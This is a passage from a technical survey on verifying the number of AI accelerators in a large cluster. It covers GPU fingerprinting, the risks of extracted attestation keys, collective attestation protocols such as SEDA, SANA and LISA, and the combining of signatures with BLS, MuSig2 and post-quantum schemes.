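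Alpay and Alpay tried this on five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200. They kept the RTX 5090 fully loaded for six hours and mapped it about once a minute. The median jitter of an SM's delay was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay.

They then tested whether the maps could separate the RTX 5090 from the RTX PRO 6000. They rescaled each SM's delays to remove differences in overall speed, which left only the pattern. They assigned each of the 358 SMs to the chip that contained the most similar other SM, and all 358 assignments were correct.

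The two chips are different products, with 170 and 188 SMs and different cache sizes, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the experiment doesn't by itself show that the method can separate two chips of the same model, and they rely on earlier work for that claim. The claim matters for the example cluster, where all the accelerators are the same model.

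"Topology" in their title also refers only to the layout inside one chip, so the maps contain nothing about NVLink or any other connection between chips. They do help identify the type of chip. The B200's SMs fell into two groups of 74, one on each die, and took 30 extra cycles to reach memory on the other die. The V100, an old model, showed no such division, so an operator would have trouble substituting one for a missing B200.

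Alpay and Başaran (2026) compared two L40s in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*. The chips' average delays differed by only 0.28 cycles, but a classifier told them apart every time by the pattern of delays across their SMs. The patterns were stable under load, although the finer details shifted. A classifier trained to recognise individual SMs on an idle L40 was right only 8.5% of the time on a busy one, but reached 91.4% after training on data from the busy chip. Two chips are enough to show that the method can work, but they give very little evidence of how often two chips in 100,800 would look alike.

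A fixed latency map is also easy to copy. It is a table of numbers, so an operator could record it before selling the chip and submit the recording at every later check. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) addresses this by making the fingerprint depend on a seed. Threads on all the SMs race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. The seed determines which threads race and how long each one waits. Before the chips go on sale, someone runs the program on each one with many random seeds and stores the results. At a check, the verifier picks one of these seeds that it has never sent before and compares the chip's answer with the stored result.

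Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed, using eight for registration and two for verification. A single verification run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound is 98.5%. If the true rate were 98.5%, about 1,500 honest chips in the example cluster would fail a check, and more might fail when each chip is matched against 100,800 candidates instead of 24.

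The reverse error, mistaking one chip for another, matters more against a dishonest operator, who can search the remaining 80,000 chips for one that resembles a missing chip. If the chance that two chips match is 1 in 80,000, each missing chip has one lookalike on average, and an experiment with 24 chips cannot rule out a match rate that low. However, fingerprints do work on a random sample of devices, because the free chips outside the sample have the wrong fingerprints.

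A run takes 2.9 seconds, so registering enough seeds for two years of weekly checks, with eight runs each, would take about 40 minutes per GPU, which is manageable. Using the same test to establish location is harder, because an operator who overclocks a GPU to finish the run 1% early gains 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres through fibre and back. Tee and Happel also leave open whether somebody could simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having the chip.

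### What extracted keys do to a count

Research from 2025 and 2026 makes it unwise to assume that keys never leave their chips. Chuang and colleagues used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors whose trust status was fully up to date. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that obtained the root secret behind attestation on an AMD server processor. Since the processor derives its later attestation keys from that secret, a firmware update does not make its reports trustworthy again. A cluster's operator has full physical access to its chips, but Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) consider physical attacks out of scope, and AMD plans no fix.

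These keys came from Intel and AMD processors, and GPU keys may be harder to get. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, and that such attacks are likely to ruin the chip. An operator that destroys a working accelerator to copy its key doesn't raise the count, because the false identity only replaces the real one. Accelerators that have already failed would be a better source of keys. A large cluster produces them all the time, so the verifier has to remove their entries promptly.

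Each key that an operator extracts from a chip lowers the provable number of chips by one. The manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from, as Sakurai points out, so the thief can impersonate that chip but can't invent others. If the operator holds at most k extracted keys, N distinct identities prove that at least N − k chips took part. With 500 extracted keys, the 100,800 reports would prove that at least 100,300 chips took part. It would be far worse if someone stole the manufacturer's signing key, because the thief could then certify any number of imaginary chips.

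Closing the register to new entries limits the damage further, because keys from chips outside it are useless. Chuang and colleagues recommend a similar list for users of cloud services, naming specific processors known to be in physically secure places. An operator that extracts keys from its own enrolled accelerators can still hide that the chips have left, as in the sale of the 20,800, but it can't raise the total above the number the verifier enrolled.

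## Collecting reports from thousands of devices

Counting 100,800 accelerators requires 100,800 signed reports, and how those reports reach the verifier affects how long a check takes and which machines the verifier must trust. Researchers have studied this problem since 2015, but for networks of small embedded devices such as factory sensors, cameras and drones. These devices have weak processors, and many can communicate only with their nearest neighbours by radio.

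*Collective Remote Attestation at the Internet of Things Scale* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2020) surveys the resulting protocols and finds that all of them move part of the work onto the devices. Besides attesters and a verifier, the protocols have aggregators, which relay and combine reports, and an owner, who installs the keys and may delegate verification.

### SEDA

Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015), in *SEDA*, published the first of these protocols. The name stands for Scalable Embedded Device Attestation. It works like this:

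1. **Setup.** The owner gives each device a signing key, a certificate for that key, and a signed certificate with the hash of its approved software.
2. **Joining.** A new device exchanges certificates with each of its neighbours. Each side checks the other's certificates and stores the hash of the other's approved software. The two also agree on a secret key that only they share.
3. **Building the tree.** The verifier sends a nonce to any one device. That device picks a session number and sends it to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. Each device takes the first neighbour that contacts it as its parent and turns down later requests with the same session number, so nobody counts it twice. The links between parents and children form a spanning tree, which connects every device to the starting device by exactly one path.
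4. **Checking the children.** Each device measures its own software and authenticates the result with the key it shares with its parent. The parent compares the result with the hash it stored when the two joined.
5. **Passing totals upward.** Each parent works out how many devices below it passed (β) and how many took part (τ). If b is 1 for a child c that passed and 0 for one that failed, then

   β = Σ (b_c + β_c) and τ = Σ (1 + τ_c),

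   where the sums run over its children.
6. **Reporting.** The starting device signs its two totals, the nonce and the hash of its own software. The verifier accepts if the signature is valid and β = τ = s − 1, where s is the number of devices it expects.

For example, a network of seven devices might have two devices below the starting device and two more below each of those. If every device passes, the two middle devices each report that 2 of the 2 devices below them passed, and the starting device reports 6 of 6. If one device at the bottom runs altered software, its parent reports 1 of 2 and the starting device reports 5 of 6. The verifier then rejects the network, but it can't identify the failed device without an extension that adds the identifiers of failed devices.

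Asokan and colleagues simulated networks of 10 to 1,000,000 devices, with a delay of 20 milliseconds on each radio link. In a tree, the run time grew logarithmically with the number of devices. In a chain or a star, it grew linearly. They based the simulations on two designs for small processors, running at 8 and 24 megahertz. An ordinary device with three neighbours needs about 610 milliseconds on the slower processor and 9 milliseconds on the faster one.

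Their formula also gives an estimate for a binary tree of about a million devices, which has 19 levels below the starting device. The computation takes about 67 seconds on the slower processor, including 57 seconds for the starting device's one signature, and less than half a second on the faster processor. Radio delays add about 0.8 seconds in either case.

SEDA is fast because the verifier checks one signature and relies on the devices for everything else. This is reasonable if attackers can only tamper with software, as Asokan and colleagues assume. But an attacker who extracts one device's keys can forge the results of every device below it in the tree. Asokan and colleagues suggest having both the parent and the grandparent check each device, which is secure as long as no two neighbouring devices are compromised, but an operator who owns all the devices can easily compromise two neighbours.

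They also describe a sampling variant. In a network of more than 100,000 devices, checking about 9% of them gives a result with 95% confidence and a margin of error of one percentage point. In the example cluster, one percentage point is about 1,000 accelerators, so the method could estimate how many run outdated firmware but could not support a claim about every accelerator.

### SANA, LISA and ERASMUS

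*SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) removes the need to trust the devices in the middle of the tree. Each device signs with its own key, and the aggregators only combine signatures. A new signature scheme makes this possible while keeping the result short. A corrupt aggregator can block a report but can't forge one, so ordinary routers or cloud servers can act as aggregators. If an attacker extracts one device's key, only that device's result becomes unreliable.

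Anyone with the network's combined public key can check the final result. In SEDA, by contrast, devices authenticate their results with secrets shared only with their parent devices. Public checking would suit a treaty because each member state could verify the same evidence for itself.

SANA also identifies the devices that failed and the software they run. The combined response is 32 bytes if every device passes. Each failed device adds 32 bytes, and each distinct version of bad software adds 20, so a hundred failed devices with the same outdated firmware would make it about 3.3 kilobytes.

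In simulation, SANA attested 1,000,000 devices in 2.5 seconds. One signature takes 2.2 seconds on the small processor that Ambrosin and colleagues used. All the devices sign at the same time, so signing probably accounts for most of the total. SEDA was faster, but the difference was as small as 1.5 seconds when SANA used more powerful machines as aggregators.

In *LIghtweight Swarm Attestation*, Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2017) objected that SEDA left practical matters open, such as how long the verifier should wait for an answer, and proposed two protocols. In LISA-α, each device sends its own report to its parent, which forwards it unchecked. The verifier examines every report and lists which devices passed, failed or didn't reply. In LISA-s, each device waits for its children's reports, checks them, and sends its parent a single report that lists all the devices below it.

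Carpent and colleagues compared LISA-α and LISA-s in emulated radio networks of up to 40 devices. LISA-s took two to eight times as long, depending on how much memory each device had to measure, but LISA-α sent up to three times as much data. If a link breaks at the wrong moment in LISA-s, the verifier loses the results of the whole branch below it, while in LISA-α some of those reports may still arrive.

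Both protocols can run with one secret key shared by all the devices, because Carpent and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope. In a GPU cluster, an operator who extracted that key from one device could forge every report. Carpent and colleagues also discuss giving each device its own key, which needs little change in LISA-α.

All these protocols measure a device when the verifier requests it, so malware can escape detection by deleting itself before the request and returning later. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) has each device measure itself on a schedule and store the results until the verifier collects them. Each record contains the time, a hash of the memory, and an authentication code made with a protected key. The records can be stored in unprotected memory because malware can't forge them, and a missing or altered record reveals its presence.

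If a device measures itself every T_M minutes and the verifier collects every T_C minutes, each collection must fetch T_C/T_M records, rounded up. On a 1-gigahertz board with 10 megabytes of memory to measure, handing over stored records took 0.015 milliseconds, while measuring on request took 285.6 milliseconds. LISA-α can relay the records because it forwards reports without processing them.

Scheduled measurement would help against an operator that restores the declared cabling an hour before a check and changes it back an hour after. If each accelerator recorded the state of its links every ten minutes and the verifier collected the records once a day, it would receive 144 records per accelerator, or 14.5 million for the example cluster. An operator that knew the schedule could still restore the declared cabling just before each measurement, so the intervals would have to be unpredictable,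 which ERASMUS already allows. A harder requirement to meet is that each accelerator needs a clock that software cannot change. Even with such a clock, an operator that physically attacked it could produce records for any time it chose.

### How much the verifier learns

A protocol that returns "all healthy" gives the verifier much less information than one that returns a list. Carpent and colleagues call this difference Quality of Swarm Attestation, and their LISA paper defines four levels of it. The table matches each level to the claims about a cluster.

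| Level | What the verifier learns | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Whether every device passed | Membership and count, but only if the result depends on a signature from every key on the verifier's own list |
| Intermediate | Something in between, such as how many passed | Count, if the verifier trusts the devices that did the adding |
| List | Which devices passed | Membership and count |
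| Full | Which devices passed and how they are connected | Links as well, if the connections are scale-up links |

A total is weak evidence of how many devices a cluster has, because the verifier cannot check it for duplicates or compare it with the registers of other clusters. Doing either requires device identities, so a cluster check should aim for at least the list level, though no level can show that every device was reported.

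The full level is also of limited use for the link claim. Carpent and colleagues explain how LISA-s could return the tree of parents and children instead of a list. A tree of 100,800 accelerators has 100,799 links, but the cluster has about 3.6 million pairs of accelerators that share a rack's NVLink switches. The tree also records only the paths that the messages took, so if they went over Ethernet, it contains no information about NVLink.

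### Forty protocols compared

By 2024 there were dozens of these protocols, with conflicting terms and assumptions. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 of them in a common framework called CATT. CATT builds on the IETF architecture described earlier and separates roles that other papers combine. An initiator starts the check, a validator compares measurements with the expected values, and a relying party uses the outcome. This separation helps because the "verifier" does different work in different protocols. In SIMPLE+, for example, each device checks its own software and the verifier only collects the results.

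CATT defines one property for requests: a device should respond only to genuine ones, and only once to each. It then defines eight properties for results, by combining three distinctions:

- **Individual or group:** the result covers each device separately, or a set of devices together.
- **Weak or strong:** under the weak version, every device reported as healthy really was healthy. The strong version adds that every device reported as unhealthy really was unhealthy.
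- **Asynchronous or synchronous:** each result was correct at some moment during the check, or all the results were correct at the same moment.

The last distinction matters because malware can move between devices during a check, so that each device is clean when it is checked. An operator can cheat in the same way by using the same idle chips to answer for one building after another. Only five of the 40 protocols aim for the synchronous version, which usually needs closely synchronised clocks or special hardware. A cluster verifier can get much of the benefit by collecting reports quickly. If they all arrive within ten seconds, nobody has time to move a rack or its cables, although the operator can still forward a nonce to another site.

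The weak version is enough for a cluster verifier if the operator wants its chips to pass, as it normally does. Under a cap on training, however, an operator might want working accelerators to look broken so that they drop out of the total, and the weak version does not rule this out.

Ahmadi and colleagues checked one of the protocols, SIMPLE+, with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist within a given model. SIMPLE+ satisfied the weak asynchronous properties, for individuals and for groups, but not the strong ones. It treats a silent device as unhealthy, so an attacker can make a healthy device appear unhealthy by blocking its report.

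The analysis covered two devices and at most two rounds, and a data centre has far more devices. For the other 39 protocols, the comparison lists the properties the designers aimed for, and most designers supported their claims with proof sketches or informal arguments. Ahmadi and colleagues knew of no protocol that implements the full level, which includes topology, so a cluster verifier has no tested design to copy for the link claim.

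### What changes in a cluster

The embedded protocols rely on a trusted owner, and recent work has not changed this. In SEDA the owner certifies both the devices and their approved software, and in SANA the owner supplies the combined public key. *SeCA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds defences against physical attacks and against malware that hijacks a running program, but still relies on a trusted network owner. *ESAU* (October 2026) lets an untrusted cloud server do the verifying, but its definition of security still concerns devices that the owner has authenticated.

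The owner of a GPU cluster is also its operator, so the manufacturer's certificates and the verifier's signed register would have to replace the owner's certificates. SANA's authorisation tokens would also have to be removed. In SANA, a verifier needs a token signed by the owner before it can start a check. This protects small devices from floods of false requests, but it would let a cluster operator refuse an inspection.

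SEDA and SANA are also designed to let the verifier work without knowing the network's layout. Asokan and colleagues give the example of a factory that hires an outside maintenance firm and wants to keep its setup secret. But the layout is part of what a cluster verifier has to check.

The practical reasons for building a tree are weaker too. Carpent and colleagues argue that it is hard for a verifier to contact every device directly, because it must either go through them one by one or broadcast a request and keep track of each device while it waits. Keeping track of 100,800 accelerators at 100 bytes each takes about 10 megabytes of memory, which is little for a server. Each accelerator sits in a server with capable processors and an Ethernet connection, and doesn't depend on its neighbours to pass on messages.

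### Three ways to collect 100,800 reports

A rough calculation shows how much a tree would save. Suppose a report and its certificates total 10 kilobytes, the verifier has a 10-gigabit connection and 64 processor cores, and one core takes a millisecond to check a signature. The verifier already checked the certificates at enrolment, so it only needs to check one new signature per accelerator. The whole cluster can share one nonce because each accelerator signs it with a different key.

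In the **direct design**, the verifier contacts every accelerator through its server. The reports total about 1 gigabyte, which takes 0.8 seconds to receive and 1.6 seconds to check.

In the **rack design**, one server in each rack collects the reports from the rack's 72 accelerators. It can forward the original reports, or check them itself and send only a signed total.

In the **deep tree**, each accelerator checks up to two others and passes totals upward, as in SEDA. With 100,800 accelerators, the tree has 17 levels.

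The table counts each request and each report once per step and ignores the steps inside a server. The times exclude how long an accelerator takes to produce its report, which is the same in every design. The figures for silent devices assume that each level waits one second longer than the level below.

| Design | Messages in total | Messages the verifier handles | Time if all answer | Wait if one is silent | Whom the verifier must trust to check others |
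|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 201,600 | 201,600 | 2.4 s | 1 s | Nobody |
| Racks, original reports | 204,400 | 2,800 | 2.4 s | 2 s | Nobody |
| Racks, totals only | 204,400 | 2,800 | About 0.1 s | 2 s | 1,400 collectors |
| Deep tree, totals only | 201,600 | 2 | About 0.1 s | 17 s | 50,400 accelerators |

The tree moves work away from the verifier and saves about two seconds when nothing fails. It doesn't reduce the number of messages, because every accelerator still has to receive a request and send an answer. The tree is the slowest design when some accelerators are down, as they nearly always are in a cluster of this size. LISA-s would be far worse if the verifier used it unchanged, because it assumes that the shape of the network is unknown and allows for the worst case, a single line of devices. At one second per device, the verifier's time limit would be 28 hours.

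Forwarding every original report through the tree, as LISA-α does, would remove the need for trust. But each report would pass through many accelerators on its way up, raising the total from 100,800 transmissions to about 1.6 million.

Trust matters more than these delays. Suppose again that the operator has secretly sold 20,800 accelerators. In the rack design with totals, the operator could hide the sale by corrupting 289 collectors, which are its own servers. In the deep tree, one compromised accelerator two steps below the top would be enough, because about 25,000 others report through it. The tree also needs accelerators that can check each other's reports, but NVIDIA's attestation procedure has no such step. If the servers did the checking instead, the verifier would rely on the operator's machines at every level.

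The direct design and the rack design with original reports avoid this problem, since a server that only forwards signed reports can delay or drop them but can't alter them unnoticed. Of the two, the rack design is easier to run because it has 1,400 connections to maintain instead of 100,800. If a collector fails, the verifier stops receiving reports from 72 accelerators at once, but it can then request them from each accelerator directly.

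## Combining thousands of signatures into one

Even if one server in each rack forwards the reports, the verifier still has to check 100,800 signatures. Some signature schemes let anybody merge many signatures into a single short one, so one check covers them all. SANA, the swarm attestation protocol that tolerates corrupt aggregators, uses such a scheme.

Cryptographers distinguish between a multi-signature, in which many signers sign the same message, and an aggregate signature, in which each signer may sign a different one. Neither kind gets longer as more devices sign. Ambrosin and colleagues point out that verifying the combined signature takes a fixed number of computationally intensive operations in most multi-signature schemes, while every aggregate scheme they knew of needed more for each additional signer.

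If each accelerator signs its complete report, every message is different because the report includes the accelerator's unique identifier. If every accelerator signed only "my firmware is on the approved list" and the verifier's nonce, the messages would be identical and a multi-signature, which takes less computation, would be enough.

### BLS signatures

The standard scheme for both purposes is BLS, named after its inventors Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. The Ethereum blockchain uses it to fit the votes of about a million participants into a few kilobytes, according to *Quantum Disruption* (2025). For this reason, much of the recent research on combining signatures comes from blockchain projects.

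BLS works with points on an elliptic curve. Let G be a fixed public point and H a hash function that turns a message into a point. Anyone can add two points or multiply a point by a whole number x, but no ordinary computer can feasibly work out x from G and x·G.

- Device i picks a secret number x_i and publishes the key P_i = x_i·G.
- To sign a message m, it computes S_i = x_i·H(m).
- Anyone can combine the signatures by adding them: S = S_1 + S_2 + … + S_n.
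- The verifier adds the public keys and tests whether e(S, G) = e(H(m), P_1 + P_2 + … + P_n).

The function e is a pairing, which takes two points and turns their multipliers into an exponent: e(a·A, b·B) = e(A, B)^(ab). If every device signed, both sides of the test equal e(H(m), G) raised to the power x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n. The verifier computes two pairings, whether there are two signers or 100,800.

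If the messages differ, the right-hand side becomes e(H(m_1), P_1) × … × e(H(m_n), P_n). Checking then takes n + 1 pairings (*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, 2025), or 100,801 for the example cluster. At half a millisecond per pairing, that is about 50 seconds on one processor core. The combined signature is still short, but the verifier saves much less time than when the messages are identical.

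### Rogue keys

Adding public keys together is dangerous if the operator can choose one of them. Suppose devices 1 to k have honest keys. The operator picks a number a and registers one more key:

P_rogue = a·G − (P_1 + … + P_k)

P_1 + … + P_k + P_rogue = a·G

Since the operator knows a, it can compute a·H(m), which passes the check as a signature by all k + 1 devices. If k is 100,799, an ordinary computer could sign for the whole example cluster with every accelerator switched off.

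One fix is to require a proof of possession, in which each device shows that it knows the secret behind its public key, for example by signing that key. The operator can't do this for P_rogue because its secret is *a* minus the sum of everyone else's secrets, which the operator doesn't know. Ambrosin and colleagues recommend a separate hash function for these proofs, so that nobody can pass off an ordinary signature as one. The verifier would collect the proofs at enrolment. A manufacturer can also prevent the attack by generating every key inside the chip and never certifying a key that somebody else supplies.

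The other fix is to give each key a weight w_i, which is a hash of P_i together with the full list of keys. The combined key is then w_1·P_1 + … + w_n·P_n, and each signature gets the same weight as its key. Any change to the rogue key changes all the weights, so the operator can't make the other keys cancel out. Devices don't have to prove possession of their private keys, but the verifier has to recalculate 100,800 weights whenever the register changes. Proofs of possession are better for a cluster that replaces devices often, because the verifier can remove a failed accelerator by subtracting its key from the combined key.

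### Schnorr multi-signatures

BLS needs pairings, which are slow and require special curves. Schnorr signatures work on ordinary curves, and a protocol called MuSig2 lets a group produce one Schnorr signature together. In simplified form, with P as the weighted sum of the public keys, it goes like this:

1. Each device picks a fresh secret number r_i and sends R_i = r_i·G.
2. A coordinator adds these points to get R and sends R back to everyone.
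3. Each device computes c, a hash of P, R and the message, and replies with s_i = r_i + c·w_i·x_i.
4. The coordinator adds the replies to get s. The signature is the pair (R, s), and the verifier tests whether s·G = R + c·P.

The real protocol uses two secret numbers per device, which keeps it secure when several signing sessions run at once. Boschini, Takahashi and Tibouchi list this property among the main goals of multi-signature schemes, along with few rounds of messages, a single combined key, and safety without proofs of possession. *Putting Multi into Multi-Signatures* (Lehmann and Özbay, 2025) presents a two-round scheme that has a combined key, needs no pairings, and has a tighter security proof for settings with many users.

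The result takes about 64 bytes on a common curve and looks like one person's signature. The extra round is a problem for large clusters because R includes a contribution from every device, so if one accelerator fails before step 3, the others have to start again without it. If each accelerator has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing between the rounds, an attempt by the whole example cluster succeeds only 37% of the time. With BLS, the collector leaves out the missing signature and continues.

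MuSig2 also requires each chip to store a secret between rounds and never use it twice. Two replies with the same r_i and different values of c are enough to calculate the chip's key. The operator controls the chip's power supply and every message it receives, so trying to make the chip reuse a secret would be an obvious attack.

### Signing a common message, with exceptions

A multi-signature requires every device to sign the same message, but a device with altered firmware must not be able to sign that it is healthy. SANA (Ambrosin et al.) handles this with an "optimistic aggregate signature". Each device compares its own measurement with the approved list. If it finds a match, it signs a default message made up of a hash of the list, the verifier's nonce and a counter. If not, it signs its measurement.

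Suppose that in one rack of 72 accelerators, numbers 3 and 17 run old firmware A, number 40 doesn't answer, and the other 69 are healthy. If P is the sum of all 72 keys, the verifier tests whether

e(S, G) = e(H(M), P − P_3 − P_17 − P_40) × e(H(A), P_3 + P_17).

This takes three pairings. A thousand accelerators with firmware A would also need only three pairings, plus a thousand quick additions. The response has to name every exception, so a collector can't move a device from one group to another without making the equation fail.

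Ambrosin and colleagues timed the operations in 2016 on a small Amazon cloud server. Adding one public key took 0.33 milliseconds, so adding all 100,800 would take 33 seconds, but the verifier can do this once, at enrolment. After that, each check takes about 8 milliseconds per distinct message and 0.33 milliseconds per exception. SANA's published attestation protocol is designed for the case where every device answers, although its signature scheme can handle the absences that are normal in a large cluster.

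Accelerators running different approved firmware versions all sign the same default message, M, so if someone later finds a flaw in one version, the signature can't be used to identify which accelerators were running it. Using a separate message for each approved version would fix this, but it would require one more pairing per version and a list of the devices in each group.

### How much a cluster saves

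NVIDIA's hardware uses ECDSA signatures on the P-384 curve, which take 96 bytes each. The example cluster produces 100,800 of them per check, or 9.7 megabytes. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (Lie and Marsh, 2026) gives the length of a combined BLS signature as 96 bytes in Ethereum's version and 48 in a version with longer public keys. The verifier also needs to know which accelerators signed. A bitmap with one bit per accelerator takes 12,600 bytes, so with a 48-byte signature the total is about 12.6 kilobytes, or 1/765 the size of the separate signatures. If only 200 accelerators are missing, a 425-byte list of their numbers can replace the bitmap.

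At one millisecond per ECDSA signature, checking all the cluster's signatures takes 101 seconds on one core, or 1.6 seconds on 64. A commenter on *Lattice-based signature aggregation*, a post by Nevado, Kim and Stopar, estimates that adding 10,000 BLS signatures takes 10 milliseconds and checking the result takes one millisecond. At that rate, a collector would need about 0.1 seconds to combine the cluster's signatures, and the verifier would still need about a millisecond to check the result, plus the time to subtract the keys of missing devices.

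Combining the signatures shrinks the cluster's gigabyte of reports per check by only about 1%, because signatures are a tiny part of what the accelerators send. The common message reduces the reports much more, since a healthy accelerator that signs M doesn't have to send its 64 measurement records. But then the chip itself has to compare its measurements with the list, and the verifier can't check the records later. A verifier with a fast connection and 64 cores gains only a couple of seconds, which hardly justifies a new signature scheme.

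The case for aggregation is stronger when other people also have to check the evidence. If the verifier collects evidence every ten minutes, a year of separate signatures takes 509 gigabytes, and a year of complete reports takes 53 terabytes. A year of BLS signatures with bitmaps takes 665 megabytes, which any member of a treaty could download and check. Each member would also need to download the accelerators' public keys once, which adds 9.7 megabytes. If the members trust the inspectorate, they don't need aggregation, because the inspectorate can sign a statement that the check passed. Aggregation helps most when the members don't trust the inspectorate or each other.

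An archive of combined signatures is harder to use in a dispute because, as Lie and Marsh explain, nobody can generally recover an individual BLS signature from the combined one. An inspector who wants to prove what a particular accelerator signed must either present the whole combined signature with its list of signers or keep the individual signatures for as long as a dispute might arise.

### Finding a bad signature

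One invalid signature makes the whole combined signature invalid. *CoRA* (Diop, Laurent and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who disconnects one device and adds a random value in place of its signature. The check fails, the verifier can't tell which device was responsible, and the attacker can repeat the attack next time. An operator could use this to delay an inspection, blaming every failure on faulty hardware.

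Diop and colleagues' solution replaces signatures with authentication codes based on a secret that each device shares with the verifier. The verifier can then trace a false contribution to its source. This suits an electricity company that owns and checks its own meters. In a cluster, the chip maker would have to give the verifier a secret for every accelerator, and treaty partners couldn't check the result without those secrets.

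Keeping the individual signatures until the combined one passes is simpler. If it fails, the verifier asks for the sum of half the signatures, checks that, and continues with whichever half contains the error. For one bad signature among 100,800, this takes at most 17 further checks. Alternatively, the verifier could check a separate sum for each of the 1,400 racks, which takes about 1.4 seconds, and then check the 72 signatures in the rack that failed. An operator that spoils one signature in every rack forces the verifier to check all 100,800 individually, but the verifier would have had to do that without aggregation anyway.

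A check can also fail when every signature is valid. If two collectors both include the same accelerator, its signature appears twice in the sum but its key only once. Lie and Marsh note that blockchains avoid this by removing duplicates before combining signatures. Collecting by rack also avoids it, as long as each accelerator reports through one server.

SANA also proposes a limit on exceptions to keep checking fast. Once the number of unhealthy devices reaches the limit, aggregators drop any further signatures from such devices. The final check then fails, which is supposed to mean that too many devices are unhealthy, but sabotage or a lost message causes the same failure. Ambrosin and colleagues therefore suggest one combined signature for the healthy devices and another for the exceptions, so that the verifier can confirm the exceptions even if the other signature fails.

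### Chips that sign with ECDSA

No current NVIDIA accelerator offers BLS attestation. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists ECDSA P-384 as the signature algorithm for every component in a GB200 switch tray that signs measurements, including the NVLink switches. NVIDIA's GPUs also use ECDSA. Amazon's protected virtual machines do too, according to Marlin's *On-chain verification of AWS Nitro Enclave attestations*.

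Unlike BLS signatures, ECDSA signatures can't be combined by simply adding them. Each one contains a number s = (z + r·x)/k, where z is the hash of the message, x is the secret key, k is a fresh secret number and r depends on k. The divisor k is different for every signature, so the sum of many signatures has no simple relation to the sum of the keys.

New firmware could in principle derive a BLS key from the secret in the chip and certify it with the existing attestation key. The manufacturer would have to write that firmware, and every accelerator would have to install it. For chips already in use, there is a way to combine ordinary ECDSA signatures without changing them. It relies on a succinct proof, a short piece of data which shows that a certain program ran correctly and gave a certain result. Here the program would:

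1. read the register, the nonce and all the signed reports;
2. check each signature against the right key in the register;
3. reject duplicates and compare the measurements with the approved values;
4. output the number of accelerators that passed, the nonce, and a hash of the register.

The verifier checks only the proof and the output. The operator can run the program on its own servers because a false result would have no valid proof. The verifier gets answers as short as those from a tree that passes totals upward, but doesn't have to trust 1,400 collectors. The proof can also hide serial numbers and firmware details from treaty partners who shouldn't see them.

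Espresso Systems' *zk attestation verification* describes the company's use of such proofs for attestation reports from Amazon's virtual machines. The company produces them because checking the reports directly on some blockchains had become too expensive.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. *zk-X509* (2026) describes a program for proving that a person holds a valid identity certificate without revealing it, which involves checking three signatures. The program takes 47.8 million processor cycles with P-384 signatures and 11.8 million with the smaller P-256 curve. At the P-384 rate, the example cluster's signatures would take about 1.6 trillion cycles, and proving that a cycle ran correctly takes far more computation than running it.

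*zk-X509* also has a method for detecting duplicate certificate holders without identifying them. Each holder signs a fixed phrase, and the proof reveals only a hash of that signature, so a key that appears twice produces the same hash both times. Two governments could use this to find accelerators that appear in both their registers without showing each other the lists. The method works only if a key always produces the same signature for the same phrase. ECDSA normally uses a random number, so the chip would have to derive that number from the message instead, and the proof can't show that it did.

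### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could calculate the secret keys behind both ECDSA and BLS from the public keys. It could not affect checks completed before it existed, but its owner could forge old records in an archive. Publishing a hash of each record when the verifier makes it would prevent that. Accelerators still in service when such a computer arrives would need a new signature scheme.

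Post-quantum signatures are much larger than BLS signatures. *Quantum Disruption* calculates the total size of 28,000 separate signatures in three schemes that NIST, the US standards institute, has standardised or selected. Scaled to the 100,800 signatures in the example, the totals are 67 megabytes for Falcon-512, 244 megabytes for ML-DSA-44 and 1.7 gigabytes for SLH-DSA-128f. Combining these signatures would therefore save more space than combining BLS signatures does today, but it is also harder. Lie and Marsh conclude that no current scheme can simply replace BLS.

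SLH-DSA builds its signatures entirely from hash functions. Drake, Khovratovich and colleagues explain in *Hash-Based Multi-Signatures for Post-Quantum Ethereum* (2025) that such signatures lack the algebraic structure that lets BLS signatures be combined by addition. They use succinct proofs instead, and redesign the signatures so that a proof program can check them with as few hashes as possible. Their schemes are variants of XMSS, in which a device commits in advance to a long series of one-time keys and uses one per time period.

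The redesign makes proving much faster. *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation* (remix7531, 2026) reports that proving one standard SLH-DSA signature valid took 4.2 seconds on a B200. At that rate, one B200 would take almost five days to process a signature from each of the 100,800 B200s in the example cluster. Each B200 could instead prove its own signature in about four seconds, but the proofs would still have to be merged. leanEthereum's *leanVM* processes between 961 and 1,319 XMSS signatures per second on an Apple M4 Max, a laptop processor, and the slower setting gives smaller proofs.

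leanVM can also merge proofs. At the slower setting, merging four proofs that cover 700 signatures each takes about a second and gives a proof of 206 kibibytes. The example cluster would need 144 such batches and 48 merges, if it merged up to four at a time. One M4 Max would finish in about two and a half minutes, and several computers could share the work. It can still be too slow for a busy system. LambdaClass' *ethlambda* reports that merging proofs on a test network made the company's computer miss its deadlines, until engineers cut the time to about a third.

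Falcon is based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nevado and colleagues used a system called LaBRADOR to combine 10,000 Falcon signatures into a 74-kilobyte proof. On one thread of an Intel laptop processor, the proof took 5.95 seconds to produce and 2.65 seconds to check. Ten such proofs would cover the example cluster and would take about a minute to produce and 27 seconds to check. Lie and Marsh point out that including a late signature normally requires a new proof, whereas BLS needs only one addition.

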